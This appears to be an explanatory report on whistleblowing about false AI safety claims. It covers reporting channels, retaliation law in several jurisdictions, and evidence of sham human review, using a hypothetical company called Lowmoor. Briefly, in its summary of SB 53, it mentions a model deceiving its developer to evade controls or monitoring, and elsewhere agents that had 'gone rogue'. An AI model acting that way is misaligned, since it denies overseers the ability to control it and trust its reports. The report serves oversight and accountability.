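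A report to the SEC needs a connection to investors or securities law. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the agency alleging that the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could penalise workers for raising concerns with federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and that it published its first whistleblowing policy a few months later. The letter was about restrictions on speaking, not a false safety claim, but it shows that insiders at a private AI company can take a complaint to the SEC.

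Anyone can report to the FTC through a website designed for consumers. Its shared database took in about 6.5 million reports in 2024, so a tip about a missing weapons filter could easily go unnoticed. A lawyer who contacts the staff already investigating AI companies would probably have a better chance of getting their attention.

A member of Congress can act quickly and publicly. On 9 September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI questions about AI agents that had gone rogue and requested answers within fifteen days. One question quoted an OpenAI employee's comment to Time magazine that "externally, this feels like a big warning shot". But a company can refuse to answer such a letter, or answer it vaguely, unless a committee is prepared to issue a subpoena.

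The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, opened its whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can submit documents with their reports and can answer follow-up questions while remaining anonymous. The Commission asks for a professional connection to the provider but doesn't mention a residence requirement, so an engineer in San Francisco could apparently use the tool if her company offers its model in the EU.

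A good tip also makes the AI Office's other powers more useful. Unless someone tells the office that Lowmoor ran its weapons test five times, officials might ask only for "the evaluation results" and not notice that the results of two runs were missing.

### Lawyers and support organisations

An independent lawyer can work out which laws apply to a concern before anyone at the company learns of it. In the United States, conversations with a lawyer to get legal advice are normally privileged, so courts generally can't force the lawyer or the client to disclose what they said. Conversations with non-lawyers at a support organisation may not be protected, so it makes sense to ask at the start who is a lawyer. Neither lawyers nor support organisations can order a company to produce documents during a first consultation, but they can help someone reach an authority that can.

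AIWI connects insiders with lawyers who work for free and helps them find money for legal costs. Through its Third Opinion service, insiders can also ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. The engineer at Lowmoor might ask whether a certain kind of filter would normally cover business customers, and learn of an innocent explanation.

Psst, a non-profit for technology workers, offers an encrypted digital safe where people can leave information before deciding what to do with it. Its lawyers look for deposits about the same problem, so several people can come forward together. This could be particularly helpful in AI companies, where few people see both the company's safety claims and its actual practice.

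The Signals Network gives whistleblowers legal, psychological and practical support, including help with the media. AIWI quotes the network's advice to seek legal counsel as early as possible, even when reporting anonymously. The National Whistleblower Center campaigns for stronger laws and helps people find lawyers. It has particular experience of US federal programmes such as the SEC's, which can pay rewards.

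### The press and public statements

Anyone can approach a journalist. Journalists can't compel a company to produce anything, but they can promise anonymity and publish evidence that makes a denial hard to sustain. In a 2024 letter to OpenAI, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, described a 2022 test of the then-unreleased GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine in India, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied it, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee's report and scrutiny from the press.

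Many insiders go public anonymously. AIWI found that anonymous disclosures in one year outnumbered all the named cases it had documented over almost a decade. It credits these anonymous disclosures with consequences including a change to an internal policy at Meta and a French police raid on xAI's offices. But AIWI can count only the disclosures that became public. Nobody knows how many people contacted a journalist who couldn't confirm their story or didn't think it was worth publishing.

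Going to the press is also legally riskier than going to an authority. SB 53 doesn't list journalists among the recipients of protected reports, and OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised "media leaks" as misconduct. According to that policy, the law may protect public disclosure by staff in the EU in limited circumstances. These include cases where the person has already reported internally or to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, where there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or where there is a reasonable fear that someone will destroy the evidence.

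Anthropic commits in its framework not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. These clauses forbid someone from speaking badly of an employer. The commitment doesn't release anyone from a duty to keep information confidential, so a former employee might be free to write that she distrusts the company's filters but not to publish the logs that led her to distrust them.

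### Whether to report inside or outside first

Reporting internally makes most sense when the problem looks like a mistake. Colleagues know the system, so a two-line message may be enough for them to find and fix the fault and correct the company's public statement. If they do nothing, the message is at least evidence of what the company knew.

The case for reporting outside the company first is stronger when the people who would receive an internal report are the ones making the false claim. An internal report gives them time to prepare an explanation, restrict access to the logs or work out who complained. Outside investigators can demand records before that happens. But they may have few staff who can read a monitoring log, and a screenshot without explanation may mean nothing to them. A useful report needs to identify the company's statement, explain what the system did instead and name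 the records that would settle the question.

Reporting internally first also appears to increase the risk of retaliation. AIWI reports that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, while 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had done so. If the 75% figure applied to everyone who reports, those who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of the others. This estimate is rough, because successful cases may not be typical of all reports. But a large difference is to be expected, since an employer can't retaliate against a whistleblower it doesn't know about.

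A person can report a concern through more than one channel. OpenAI tells staff that they can go to an outside authority without notifying the company, and SB 53 doesn't require covered employees to report internally first. Someone who does start internally can use the monthly updates to judge whether the company is investigating. If two updates give no sign that anyone has checked the filter, there is little reason to wait for a third.

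Published statistics are of little help in choosing a channel. None of the six companies that AIWI rated publishes the outcomes of its internal channel, although Anthropic once informally told METR how much staff used its system. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information on covered employees' reports each year, but only from January 2027. The European Commission gives no count of reports in its description of the AI Office tool. The SEC publishes totals, and received about 25,000 whistleblower tips in the 2024 financial year. However, more than 14,000 of those came from two people, and the total doesn't show how many tips concerned AI safety.

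### People who don't work for the company

Customers, academics and other outsiders can't use SB 53's internal process, but most of the authorities will accept their reports. The European AI Office has a separate Complaint Tool for individuals and organisations with no professional link to the provider, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. Another channel serves downstream providers, the businesses that build products on someone else's general-purpose model. They may be the first outsiders to notice that a promised safeguard isn't working.

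Outsiders can also report a concern directly to the company. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* gives an email address where users can report safety issues and ways to bypass the models' safeguards. This is a sensible place to send evidence that a filter has failed, but it is less suitable for evidence that the company knew and lied about it.

Contractors have more options than the public. OpenAI covers them in its policy, but asks members of its extended workforce to report first to their own employer if the concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. Someone who grades a model's answers for an outside vendor may not know whether OpenAI employees are involved, for example whether one of them switched off a filter. If she reports to the vendor first, the vendor decides whether to tell OpenAI.

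## Whom does the law protect from retaliation, and for which disclosures?

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason, including reporting a concern to the right office, unless a specific law forbids it. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the existing protection as a patchwork of state and federal statutes and judge-made rules. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general.

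Each of these laws protects a whistleblower only if she passes four tests: who is reporting, what the report is about, who receives it, and how well founded her belief is. Suppose Lowmoor's engineer has seen logs proving that the weapons filter is off, and she tells a newspaper. California's whistleblower statutes would not protect her, because a newspaper is not a recipient they cover, even though she passes the other three tests.

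A report that passes all four tests is a protected disclosure, and harm an employer inflicts because of it is retaliation. Retaliation includes more than dismissal. *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a law firm's guide, lists bad performance reviews that are inconsistent with an employee's record, unwelcome transfers, exclusion from meetings, and a series of smaller acts that together would deter a reasonable person from reporting.

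### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code matters most, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. It protects employees of almost every employer in the state, whatever their job. To be protected, a report must concern a suspected violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. It must go to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section also protects employees who give evidence to a public body holding an inquiry.

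The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the law has been broken, but she doesn't have to be right. An engineer who has read the filter's settings and found unscreened conversations in the logs has reasonable cause, while one who only heard at lunch that "the filters are a joke" probably doesn't. The employee's motive is irrelevant, according to the law firm's guide. The section protects only reports of suspected violations, so it doesn't cover a complaint about management such as "Leadership doesn't care about safety."

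Section 1102.5, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), protects a disclosure even if making it is part of the employee's job, so someone paid to monitor filters can make a protected disclosure in her weekly report. It protects a policy writer who refuses to put a sentence in a system card when publishing it would break the law. It also protects employees whom the company punishes because it wrongly suspects them of reporting or because a relative reported. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) lists the lack of protection for family members among SB 53's weaknesses, since couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 already fills part of that gap when the relative reported a violation of law.

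Until 2026, though, section 1102.5 offered limited protection to people reporting AI safety concerns, because little of what might worry a safety researcher was illegal. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company whose tests show that users can get extremely effective help with a biological weapon from its model. If the company releases the model anyway without breaking any law, section 1102.5 doesn't protect a tester who tells the government.

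### What SB 53 added

SB 53 addressed this by making some of the conduct illegal, which brought reports of it within section 1102.5. It also created a separate protection, section 1107.1, for reports of certain dangers even when nobody has broken the law.

Section 1107.1 protects only covered employees of frontier developers, the staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The text on the legal reference site FindLaw lists four kinds of incident:

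- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

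Nobody yet knows how many people this covers. LawAI points out that anyone in information security is in some sense responsible for the risk that an outsider will steal the weights, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading could cover only the safety team, or even only the part of it that works on catastrophic risk. The engineer who maintains Lowmoor's weapons filter has a good argument for being covered under either reading. An engineer who works on the chatbot's response speed and finds that someone disabled the filter to save half a second has a much weaker argument.

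A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk has the same meaning as in the rest of the act, including the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in one incident. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from combinations of software in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

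This test is demanding for someone deciding whether to speak. LawAI notes that under the statute's wording, a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough, nor would a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. A researcher can also know that a model is dangerous without being able to estimate how many people it might kill in a single incident.

The list of recipients is also shorter than the one in section 1102.5. It consists of the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress, so a researcher who wants to report a danger that involves no legal violation would probably be safer writing to a federal agency than to a senator.

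### A false safety statement under the two sections

The narrow definition of a covered employee matters less for false statements than for dangers. If Lowmoor falsely says that its filter screens every conversation, it may be violating SB 53, a state statute, so section 1102.5 protects any Lowmoor employee who reports it with reasonable cause. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves this right for people who aren't covered employees. LawAI considers this the first legal protection for employees who correct what companies say about their safety frameworks, though it applies only when they do so to the authorities or inside the company.

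The text of section 1107.1 on FindLaw lists violations of SB 53 as a ground for protection separate from catastrophic risk. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two lawyers at a firm that represents whistleblowers, describes the act as protecting only people who report catastrophic risk. The article also credits SB 53 with stopping confidentiality agreements that bar employees from speaking publicly, but the section overrides such agreements only for reports to the recipients it names.

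A covered employee who reports the false statement can use both sections. The extra benefits include the company's anonymous reporting process and an explicit ban on contracts that would prevent the report. An employee may use the anonymous process if she believes in good faith that the company broke the law, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI observes that someone with an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the process as intended, have her identity revealed, and not be protected by section 1107.1.

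An early draft of SB 53, dated 27 March 2025, protected employees who reported either a "critical risk", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or that a developer had made "false or misleading statements about its management of critical risk". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) summarises this draft, which didn't require companies to publish a framework or forbid them to lie about one. The final text no longer names false statements as a ground for protection, but reporting them is still protected because they violate the act.

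The draft was more generous in one respect, because it required only that the employee have reasonable cause to think the statement false or misleading. SB 53 now forbids only materially false or misleading statements, and it exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. An employee who tells her manager, "I'm sure this was an honest mistake and nobody could have spotted it, but the filter is off," has come close to saying that the statement was lawful. At a large developer she can still rely on the breach of the framework, since the good-faith exception doesn't cover it, but at a smaller one she may have no violation to report.

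In other respects the final text protects more disclosures. Breaking the framework, leaving required information out of a transparency report and failing to report a critical safety incident are now violations that every employee in California can report. The draft's two grounds would not have covered these violations in themselves. Because section 1102.5 extends to every state and federal statute, an employee can also report a false claim unrelated to catastrophe. For example, if Lowmoor advertises its chatbot as safe for lonely teenagers and its own tests show otherwise, an employee can report a suspected breach of consumer law.

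### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act will contain no whistleblower protection when it takes effect in January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the March 2026 amendments removed a section of the original act that protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier amendment.

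New York's strong general whistleblower law offsets part of this loss. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects current and former employees, and many independent contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger need not threaten a minimum number of deaths. Before going to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, but not if she reasonably fears that a supervisor would destroy evidence.

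The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of California's section 1107.1, including the definition of a covered employee. But it leaves out California's rules on burden of proof, injunctions and legal fees, and states that nothing in the act creates a private right to sue. The copied section alone would therefore give a dismissed researcher very little legal recourse.

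The same act makes up for this by amending the state's general Whistleblower Act, which does let employees sue. From January 2027 an employer may not retaliate against any employee for disclosing, or threatening to disclose, "in good faith any violation" of the AI law. The Whistleblower Act's general clauses, which cover violations of any state or federal law, specify who must receive the report. The new clause names no recipient, so read literally it could protect an employee who goes to a journalist. No court has ruled on that, and an employer would argue that the legislature meant the usual recipients.

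Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties start in January 2028, a year after the whistleblower provisions. The law's text does not similarly delay the ban on materially false statements. During 2027, an Illinois employee would therefore be more clearly protected for reporting that Lowmoor lied about its filter than for reporting that it broke its framework. In California, a breach of the framework is usually easier to allege than a false statement.

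Illinois also has a less demanding standard for what a whistleblower must believe. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* rewrote the Whistleblower Act from January 2025, replacing "reasonable cause to believe" with "good faith belief". The National Law Review expects this to make claims easier because an honest belief may be enough, though Illinois courts had not yet defined the phrase when its article was published. The 2025 changes also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and treat threats to report an employee or their family to the immigration authorities as retaliation. Because the AI industry recruits heavily from abroad, such threats could silence people who don't fear for their jobs.

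### Federal law for investors and taxpayers

Federal protection depends on who was cheated by the false statement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, or other fraud against shareholders. The report can go to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The employee must have believed there was a violation, and that belief must have been reasonable for someone with her training and knowledge.

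The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies, such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. It also covers employees of subsidiaries whose figures appear in a listed parent's accounts, including Google DeepMind's American staff. A company that raises its money privately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for years, comes under the act only once it has registered shares or must file regular reports with the SEC. Drafting a prospectus isn't enough, so the people who check the safety claims in a company's first prospectus may do that work before the act protects them.

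In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), which concerned employees of private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds, the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company's contractors as well as the company's own. But a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled the same year that the act did not protect an employee who accused his own private firm of overbilling a listed customer. On that reasoning, an engineer at privately held Lowmoor couldn't rely on the act merely because Lowmoor had lied to a listed bank about its filter.

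The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more useful at private companies because its ban on retaliation applies to any employer. But in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the ban protects only people who have reported a suspected securities violation to the SEC. Somers had told only senior managers, so he had no claim under the Act. Under the SEC's rules, the report must also be in writing and come before the retaliation. An engineer who first asks her company to correct a statement to investors therefore lacks this protection until she writes to the SEC.

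Two other laws with similar terms protect people who work on government contracts, one for civilian agencies and the other for the Defense Department and NASA. An employee of a contractor or subcontractor can report a violation of law related to a federal contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She can tell an inspector general, a member of Congress, the official who oversees the contract, or a manager at her company who is responsible for investigating misconduct. Neither law requires the company to be listed or to have trained a model of a particular size. The danger doesn't have to be related to the contract under the wording of these laws, so they could protect a report about a risk that falls below SB 53's threshold. They don't cover work for the intelligence agencies in the same way.

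The False Claims Act bans retaliation against contractors and agents as well as employees. It protects lawful efforts to stop a false claim for payment. If Lowmoor bills an agency for human review that never happens, a freelance reviewer who objects may have a stronger case under this act than under California's whistleblower laws.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects far more people than any of the American laws. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), the directive covers reports of AI Act violations from 2 August 2026. Before then, it covered only reports that fell under another heading, such as product safety, consumer protection or privacy.

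The Directive protects employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report, people who helped the reporter, and organisations connected with the reporter through work. To be protected, the reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when she reported it and that it concerned a breach the Directive covers. She can report internally or directly to an authority or an EU body such as the AI Office.

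A false statement on Lowmoor's website may not breach the AI Act by itself. An employee in Paris who reports one would therefore do better to connect it to something that does, such as misleading information that Lowmoor gave the Commission or a serious risk that it failed to reduce. The Directive also covers the false statement if it deceived consumers.

These protections work through each member state's own law, which limits their use elsewhere. An engineer in San Francisco can apparently report through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, but French or Irish employment law is unlikely to stop Lowmoor from dismissing her. Section 1102.5 may not help either, because it covers violations of American law and no court seems to have settled whether a European authority is a "government agency" under it. She would be safer sending the same facts to the California Attorney General as a suspected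 violation of SB 53.

In the United Kingdom, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects "workers", including employees, agency staff and many contractors who do the work personally. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to health or safety, or the concealment of any of these. The wrongdoing can take place abroad and break foreign law. A London employee of a Californian company could therefore rely on the Act if she told her manager that the company had violated SB 53.

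Outside the company, the British act more readily protects disclosures to regulators on an official list, each for its own subject. A false claim about a weapons filter doesn't fall neatly within the remit of the data protection or financial regulator. The act can protect a disclosure to the press, but only if the worker isn't acting for personal gain and going public is reasonable. Unless the matter is exceptionally serious, she must also have already reported it or have had reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

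### How an employee proves retaliation

Employers rarely admit to retaliation. They usually give another reason, such as poor performance, a reorganisation or a breach of confidentiality, and the outcome of the case depends on what each side has to prove about that reason.

California settled this for section 1102.5 in a case brought by Wallen Lawson, who is unrelated to the *Lawson* in the Fidelity case. Lawson stocked PPG's paint in hardware stores. He alleged that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that the stores would have to sell it at a discount and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. He complained anonymously to the company's ethics hotline twice and told the supervisor he wouldn't do it. PPG investigated and eventually ordered an end to the practice, but the supervisor continued to evaluate Lawson. Some months later PPG dismissed him for missing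 his targets.

A federal court threw out the claim because Lawson couldn't show that PPG's stated reason was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, Justice Kruger (2022) explained for the California Supreme Court why that was the wrong test. The employee has to show only that his report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, even if legitimate factors also contributed. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons if he had reported nothing. Section 1107.1 uses the same two steps.

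Suppose Lowmoor dismisses its engineer seven weeks after her report, citing two missed deadlines. She may have missed them, but if her report also contributed to the dismissal, Lowmoor must convince the court that it would have dismissed her without it. That will be difficult if three colleagues missed as many deadlines and kept their jobs. The timing also helps her, because California presumes retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of certain protected activities. Under section 98.6 of the Labor Code, these include the conduct that section 1102.5 protects. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence.

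She also has to show that the company knew or suspected that she made the report. Anonymity makes retaliation less likely, but if her manager works out who wrote the report and never says so, she will find it hard to prove why he dismissed her. Lawson avoided this difficulty by raising his objections with his supervisor in person.

Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same two steps. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), a research strategist said that UBS dismissed him after he reported pressure to skew his research. The Supreme Court held that an employee doesn't need to prove that the employer acted with "retaliatory intent", which helps employees whose managers bore them no ill will and simply found them inconvenient. California's court had said in the paint case that the state's law does require proof of retaliatory intent, although an employee can establish it by showing that the report contributed to the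 decision.

The EU Directive shifts the burden of proof further onto the employer. Once an employee shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it acted on duly justified grounds. The employee doesn't have to produce evidence linking the report to the harm, which matters because the employer usually holds that evidence.

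British law is less favourable in dismissal cases, where the report must be the sole or principal reason for the dismissal. If Lowmoor's London office dismisses an engineer mainly because it is closing her team and partly because she reported the filter, her whistleblowing claim fails. For lesser harm, such as a denied promotion, the report need only have materially influenced the decision.

### What a successful employee can recover

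An employee who wins under section 1102.5 can get her job back, along with lost pay and benefits, compensation for emotional distress, and punitive damages if the employer acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The court can also order the employer to pay her legal fees. She has three years to sue, or one year to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, according to the law firm's guide to section 1102.5. If the employer proves that it would have dismissed her anyway, she gets nothing, and an appeals court confirmed in 2025 that she cannot recover her legal fees either.

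The company may also owe the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. LawAI calls this meagre, and the maximum is 0.002% of the annual revenue at which a company becomes a large frontier developer. Damages are the more serious deterrent, because much of an AI researcher's pay can come as shares, and a company that dismisses her may face a claim for the shares she would have earned.

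Section 1107.1 mentions legal fees and injunctions but not compensation, an omission criticised in Bloomberg Government. This hardly matters for an employee who reported a false statement, because she can claim damages under section 1102.5. It matters more for a covered employee who reported a catastrophic danger that broke no law. As a fallback, Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, suggests a judge-made claim she might bring, for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. The outcome is hard to predict until a court has heard such a claim.

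The injunction may be more valuable than it sounds. A covered employee can ask a court to stop the retaliation while her case proceeds, and she needs only to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The court must consider whether the company's action would frighten other covered employees, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Without an injunction, a whistleblower can wait more than a decade. UBS dismissed Murray in 2012. He won in the Supreme Court, but in 2025 an appeals court ordered a new trial because of the wording of the jury instructions.

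The federal laws differ in what an employee can recover and where her case starts. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days and can recover her job, back pay with interest, and other losses. Dodd-Frank lets her go straight to federal court and doubles the back pay. Many American employees have signed agreements to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. Those agreements don't bind anyone suing under Sarbanes-Oxley or the federal contractor laws, but appeals courts have enforced them against Dodd-Frank claims, and they can often keep California claims out of court too.

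Illinois provides reinstatement, back pay with interest, up to $10,000 in further damages, a $10,000 penalty payable to the employee, and legal costs. Its Attorney General can also sue. EU countries must provide full compensation and some form of interim relief. British tribunals can award unlimited compensation, and an employee has seven days after her dismissal to ask the tribunal to keep her contract in force until the hearing.

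### Contracted reviewers and outside evaluators

California's protections are weaker for workers who aren't on the company's own payroll, even though LawAI notes that frontier companies often rely on contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. If a staffing firm sends a reviewer it employs to grade Lowmoor's conversations, Section 1102.5 forbids the firm to punish her for reporting Lowmoor, because the section covers reports of lawbreaking by companies other than her employer. The section may also bind Lowmoor, because its definition of "employer" includes some companies that obtain workers through a labour contractor. A freelancer has neither protection unless she can show that the company should have treated her as an employee.

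Lowmoor can't dismiss an evaluator who works for an independent testing organisation, but it can end that organisation's access to its models. American employment law generally doesn't treat this as retaliation, and LawAI points out that SB 53 gives evaluation providers no protection. But the EU Directive lists the early cancellation of a contract for goods or services as a form of retaliation, and it extends protection to the organisation that the reporter works for.

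Each entry in the table is for a person who has good grounds to report Lowmoor's false claim about its weapons filter, reports it to a recipient the law recognises, and works where that law applies.

| Law | Safety researcher | Product engineer | Contracted reviewer | Outside evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | Against the staffing firm, and possibly Lowmoor; not if freelance | Against her own employer only |
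| California, section 1107.1 | Yes | Only if managing serious safety risks is part of her job | Probably not | No |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes | Usually, even if freelance | Against her own employer only |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, from 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless she is truly independent | Against her own employer only |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | If Lowmoor is listed and she reports fraud the act covers | Same as the researcher | Possibly, if Lowmoor is listed | Uncertain |
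| Dodd-Frank | If she reported a securities violation to the SEC in writing | Same as the researcher | Against her own employer, on the same condition | Against her own employer, on the same condition |
| Federal contractor laws | If Lowmoor has a federal contract | Same as the researcher | If her employer is a subcontractor | Only if her employer is also a contractor or subcontractor |
| EU Directive | Yes | Yes | Yes, even if freelance | Yes, and so is her organisation |
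| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Yes | Yes | Usually | Against her own employer only |

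## What evidence would show that oversight is false, and why is it hard to get?

The law protects an employee who had good grounds for suspicion, even if she cannot prove what she reported. But a court must establish what happened before it can punish her employer, and the employer usually holds the records that would settle the question.

Suppose Lowmoor's safety framework states that a trained person reviews every high-risk action of its AI agent before the action runs. The agent works on customers' computer systems, and Lowmoor counts actions such as deleting a database or changing who can log in as high-risk. An engineer sees on a dashboard that the agent takes about 12,000 of these actions a day. She knows that Lowmoor has six reviewers who each work an eight-hour shift, which leaves an average of 14.4 seconds for each action.

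### How much proof each stage demands

Those figures would probably give her reasonable cause to believe that the statement is false, so section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would protect her if she told her manager or the state Attorney General. She doesn't need to have seen an unreviewed action, although that would strengthen her position. She would still be protected if Lowmoor turned out to have a second review team she had never heard of.

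Legally, an authority needs very little to open an inquiry. The US Supreme Court held in *Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated". In practice, the tip has to persuade an official who has many other tips to read. Under the SEC's whistleblower reward rules, for example, information must be "specific, credible, and timely" enough to make staff act. The engineer could meet that standard by quoting the sentence in the framework, giving the two figures and saying where she saw them, and naming the log that records the reviewers' decisions. She doesn't need the log itself, because the authority can demand it.

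A fraud complaint in federal court needs much more detail. Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone alleging fraud to "state with particularity the circumstances constituting fraud". Courts usually take this to mean that the complaint must state who made the false statement, what it said, when and where it was made, and why it was false. A judge would dismiss a complaint that merely alleged that Lowmoor doesn't really review its agent's actions. The complaint would have a better chance if it identified the framework of 3 March, the executive who approved it, and specific actions the agent took without review, with their dates.

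Rule 9(b) lets the accuser allege in general terms what the company knew. But a 1995 statute requires investors who sue for securities fraud to allege facts supporting a "strong inference" of intent or recklessness. In *Tellabs* (2007) the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Under the same statute, investors generally cannot demand the company's documents until a judge has found their complaint adequate. Because they need inside information to write that complaint, their lawyers look for former employees.

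Rule 9(b) also applies to the False Claims Act, where the complaint has to connect the falsehood to a bill. Some federal appeals courts have asked for details of an actual invoice, while the one that covers California accepts a detailed account of the scheme with reliable signs that the company billed for it. An engineer who never sees invoices might therefore be able to sue in one state but not in another.

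In a civil trial, the accuser must show that each part of the allegation is more likely true than not, while prosecutors in a criminal trial must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. By then, each side has had to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, so the evidence may be far better than anything the whistleblower saw. Public authorities can get much of this evidence earlier, by subpoena.

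Because these standards differ, two cases could have opposite outcomes without either being wrong. If Lowmoor dismissed the engineer for her report, she could win her retaliation case based on the staffing figures. The state could drop its case over the framework after finding that a contractor's staff in Manila had reviewed the rest of the actions all along.

### What the staffing figures can and can't prove

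The 14.4-second figure assumes that reviewers never take a break and that work arrives evenly. If each reviewer spends an hour a day on breaks and meetings, it falls to 12.6 seconds. If shifts run around the clock, two people are on duty at a time, and they have 7.2 seconds per action in an hour when the agent proposes 1,000 actions.

Whether that is enough depends on the action. A reviewer can check in ten seconds whether the agent is about to delete a file called "test", but not whether a 200-line script will lock a hospital out of its records. If a proper review takes two minutes on average, six people can review 1,440 actions a day, or 12% of the total. The engineer has then shown that the reviewers couldn't have reviewed every action properly, unless she is mistaken about something in the system, but she hasn't shown that any action ran without review.

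There are several innocent possibilities, and a different record would confirm or refute each of them. The quantities in the table are invented.

| Possible explanation | Time per review | Would the statement be true? | Record that would decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers approve related actions in groups of ten | 144 seconds | Yes, if they see everything in the group | Log entries listing the actions that each approval covered |
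| A contractor supplies 18 more reviewers | 57.6 seconds | Yes, if they are trained | Reviewer numbers in the log; the contractor's rota and training records |
| Software clears the 70% of actions that duplicate one a person has approved | 48 seconds | Not literally | The clearance rule, its history, and the log field showing who or what approved |
| The dashboard uses a broader definition of "high-risk" than the framework, which covers only 2,000 actions | 86.4 seconds | Yes | Both definitions and the risk label on each action |

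Under the third explanation, "every" is wrong even if the purpose was innocent, because a person did not review each duplicate. Few customers would mind if the software cleared only identical actions, so Lowmoor could argue that the error was immaterial. That argument would be much weaker if the software treated "delete the test database" and "delete the customer database" as duplicates.

A timestamped decision log would settle most disputes about whether oversight was real. It would record when the agent proposed each action, when a reviewer opened it, who decided, what they decided, and when the action ran. The framework promised review beforehand, so an action that ran at 14:02:10 and was approved at 14:02:31 would break that promise however "review" is defined. Hundreds of separate approvals one second apart would suggest that the reviewer was approving actions without examining them.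 Approvals from the account of someone who had gone home would suggest that software was making the decisions.

But a log can mislead a reader who doesn't know how the system writes it. Lowmoor's software might approve any request that nobody answers within a minute and record it as "approved", as if a person had clicked the button. An investigator would also need that day's settings and the history of changes to them.

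Whether late review is evidence of a false claim also depends on what the company promised. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes asynchronous monitoring of internal use separately from blocking interventions. Asynchronous monitoring reviews a model's actions without delaying them, while a blocking intervention can stop an action before it takes effect. An engineer who found that nobody looked at an agent's actions until the next morning would have caught Lowmoor breaking its promise. If the company had promised only to monitor its agents, the same delay might have been consistent with what it said.

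### What a sample of 40 actions can show

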